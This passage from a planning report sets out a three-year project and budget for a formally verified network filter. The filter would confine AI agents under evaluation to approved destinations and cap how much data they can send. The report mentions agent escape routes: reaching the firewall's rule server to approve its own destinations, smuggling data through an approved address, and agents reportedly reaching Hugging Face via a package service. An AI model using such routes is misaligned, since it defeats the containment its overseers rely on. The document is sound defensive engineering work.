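Each entry in this library would contain a formal statement of a common security requirement, such as "one customer's data never affects another customer's results". It would also include a plain-language explanation, examples of what the formula permits and forbids, a list of assumptions and the reviewers' names.

A proof checker cannot confirm that a formula means what people want, so whether the work is finished is only partly checkable. The team could promise 100 entries, each with two signed reviews, one program that satisfies it and several deliberately faulty programs that don't. An outsider could count those, but counting them would also encourage the team to choose easy entries. The interface gets "partly" because the idea behind an entry is stable but its text depends on the proof assistant, and the existing verified components use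 Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Dafny. Stating assumptions is easy because they are part of the product.

The teams that win ARIA's grants for verified security software are natural users because they will all need specifications, but none has agreed to use a shared specification library. Maintaining the library looks harder than finding users. Ammann lists the upkeep, governance and documentation of ARIA's own open-source tools after 2027 as an unsolved problem, and a specification library would face the same one.

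This is the only candidate that nobody else seems likely to produce. Companies write specifications for their own products and gain little from publishing and explaining them. AI systems can draft and criticise entries, and will get better at both. But Ammann also points out that a proof's value depends on who is willing to act on it. A regulator or insurer may want to know which people and institutions vouch for a specification, however good the draft is.

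### General proof library

A general proof library has users, maintainers and well-understood assumptions. But it is never finished, because people will always want more theorems, and its interface is every definition and theorem that other projects rely on. Judging by Lean's record, this work suits a permanent institution with steady funding. AI agents are also adding to such libraries quickly, so most of what a temporary team added would soon have existed anyway. The team could still sensibly build one small part that its own component needed.

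### The filter as a three-year project

One hypothetical plan starts from the firewall that Trustworthy Systems released in November 2025. Trustworthy Systems' *Firewall based on LionsOS* explains that each function runs as a separate program, isolated from the others. UNSW's *Deployable firewall based on seL4* lists features the firewall lacked for practical use, including IPv6 (the newer version of the internet protocol), address translation and tracking of open connections. An AI test environment with a few approved destinations can manage without most of these. The filter can drop all IPv6 packets, an ordinary router can translate addresses, and a fixed list of approved destinations works without connection tracking.

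The firewall has a built-in web server that lets operators change its rules while it runs. The team should remove that server, because an agent that reached it could approve its own destinations. To save time, the firewall also leaves each packet in one place in memory and passes only its location from program to program. A sender that could still write to that memory could change the packet's destination after the filter had checked it. The proof therefore has to establish that nothing else can alter a packet after the check and before it leaves.

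*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents the first verified driver for a popular Ethernet card on LionsOS, so the team could use that card on both sides of the filter.

Let O be the packets that leave through the outer card, A the approved list of addresses, and L the most data that may leave in one interval of the filter's clock. The main theorem has two parts:

∀ p ∈ O : dest(p) ∈ A

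∀ t : size(O, t) ≤ L

Here size(O, t) is the total size of the packets that leave in interval t. The cap limits how fast an agent can smuggle out data through an approved address. Another theorem rules out a filter that deletes everything by guaranteeing that a well-formed packet eventually leaves if its destination is approved, the queue has room and the cap allows it. The team also has to prove that the machine's configuration prevents every program except the filter from sending packets to the outer card's driver.

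The published assumptions would cover the processor, the network cards' access to memory, side channels and the proof tools. They would also have to cover the behaviour of seL4's system calls until Sison's group finishes its work.

Eight people could do this in three years. Two research leads write the specification, two verification engineers supervise AI provers, and two systems engineers work on the code. One person works with the users and another runs the organization. The leads and the verification engineers review one another's specifications, and nobody approves their own.

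| Month | Milestone | Reason to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Two testing organizations agree to the specification and promise to install the filter | Nobody commits |
| 12 | An unverified version runs in front of real evaluations | It disrupts too many legitimate tests |
| 18 | The proof checker accepts the theorems about the filter's code | Someone else has released an equivalent filter |
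| 24 | The proof covers the whole machine's configuration | Users cannot check a remaining assumption |
| 30 | Outside attackers finish their test | They break a theorem's assumptions in a realistic way |
| 36 | The new maintainer takes over | The maintainer cannot repair the proof alone |

The team gives users the unverified version early so that, if users discover in month 12 that they need a different rule, it has not already proved the wrong one.

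### Attackers and a handover exercise

In the acceptance test, professional attackers would get six weeks, as in the HACMS drone trials, along with the full source code, administrator rights on the agent's machine and the best AI models available. They would succeed if they sent a packet to an address outside A, exceeded the cap, changed the list or made the filter stop filtering while traffic still flowed.

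The same attackers should also attack an unverified filter with the same layout, a comparison that HACMS lacked. The team should plant mistakes in a few copies of the specification, for example a cap that counts packets instead of bytes, and ask outside reviewers to find them. If the reviewers miss most of the mistakes, their approval of the real specification is weak evidence that it is correct.

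An attacker might also get data out through an approved service, as OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a package service in July. That would not contradict the theorem, but the team should record it so users know which services are dangerous to approve.

Six months before the team disbands, the future maintainer should test the handover by making a real change, such as adding IPv6 support, and repairing the specification and proof without the original team's help. AI provers should do much of the repair. This would show whether the new maintainers understand the specification well enough to judge the result, which documentation alone cannot establish.

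### What it would cost

A team can estimate the effort for the proof itself from seL4. Its specification is 4,900 lines and its correctness proof took 11 person-years, according to a table on Heiser's blog, microkerneldude. If the filter, its drivers and its configuration need five specifications of 1,000 lines each, then by the square rule the proofs would take about 11 person-years as a single block and a little over 2 as independent modules. Both figures probably have wide margins, because proof length varies widely between systems. The same table lists 34 lines of proof per line of specification for seL4, 68 for the CertiKOS kernel, and about 10 for Ironclad, whose developers used more automatic tools.

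The next table takes the cautious figure of 11. All the other entries are assumptions.

| Work, in person-years | People write the proofs | AI writes most of the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and list of threats | 4 | 5 |
| Code, drivers and configuration | 6 | 4 |
| Proofs | 11 | 2 |
| Review of specifications and assumptions | 2 | 5 |
| Users, documentation and handover | 5 | 5 |
| Management | 3 | 3 |
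| Total | 31 | 24 |

When an AI system writes the proofs instead of people, proof labour falls by more than four-fifths, but total labour falls by less than a quarter. Specification and review grow from about a fifth of the work to more than two-fifths. Review grows because people who write a proof by hand spend months working with the specification and notice its mistakes along the way. When an AI system writes the proof, someone has to look for those mistakes deliberately.

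The budget allows for between 18 and 30 person-years and assumes an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 18 person-years | 30 person-years | Assumed |
| Cost per person-year | $333,000 | $500,000 | Low figure from Gerko's grant to the Mathlib Initiative, high figure assumed |
| Outside attackers | $0.4 million | $1.3 million | ARIA's red-team budget, divided among three to six teams |
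| Computing for AI provers | $0.5 million | $3 million | Assumed |
| Maintenance after the end | $1 million | $3 million | Assumed |
| Total | $8 million | $22 million | |

People account for two-thirds to three-quarters of the total, close to the 70 per cent that IFP assumes for its own security FRO. The number of person-years is the least certain input and affects the result most.

Cheap proofs save seven person-years of work, worth $2.3–3.5 million, but computing costs could use up most of that. The larger saving probably comes after the handover, when a maintainer can have the proof redone for each change instead of employing specialists to repair it.

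The low budget estimate is close to the £7 million that ARIA gave its ecosystem FRO but well below the $20–50 million usual for an FRO, and a team of eight is smaller than the usual minimum of ten. An existing group such as Trustworthy Systems could probably build the filter with a grant, so the project is not a natural FRO by Marblestone's rule. ARIA's grants for verified security software, at up to £3.5 million, would cover little more than half the low estimate.

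A funder who wanted a full-sized organization could combine the filter with the specification library. The filter's specification would be the library's first entry, and the attackers' results would help reviewers learn what they tend to miss. Work on the library could easily displace the organization's other work, since there is always another requirement to formalise, so the funder should agree on the list of entries at the start.
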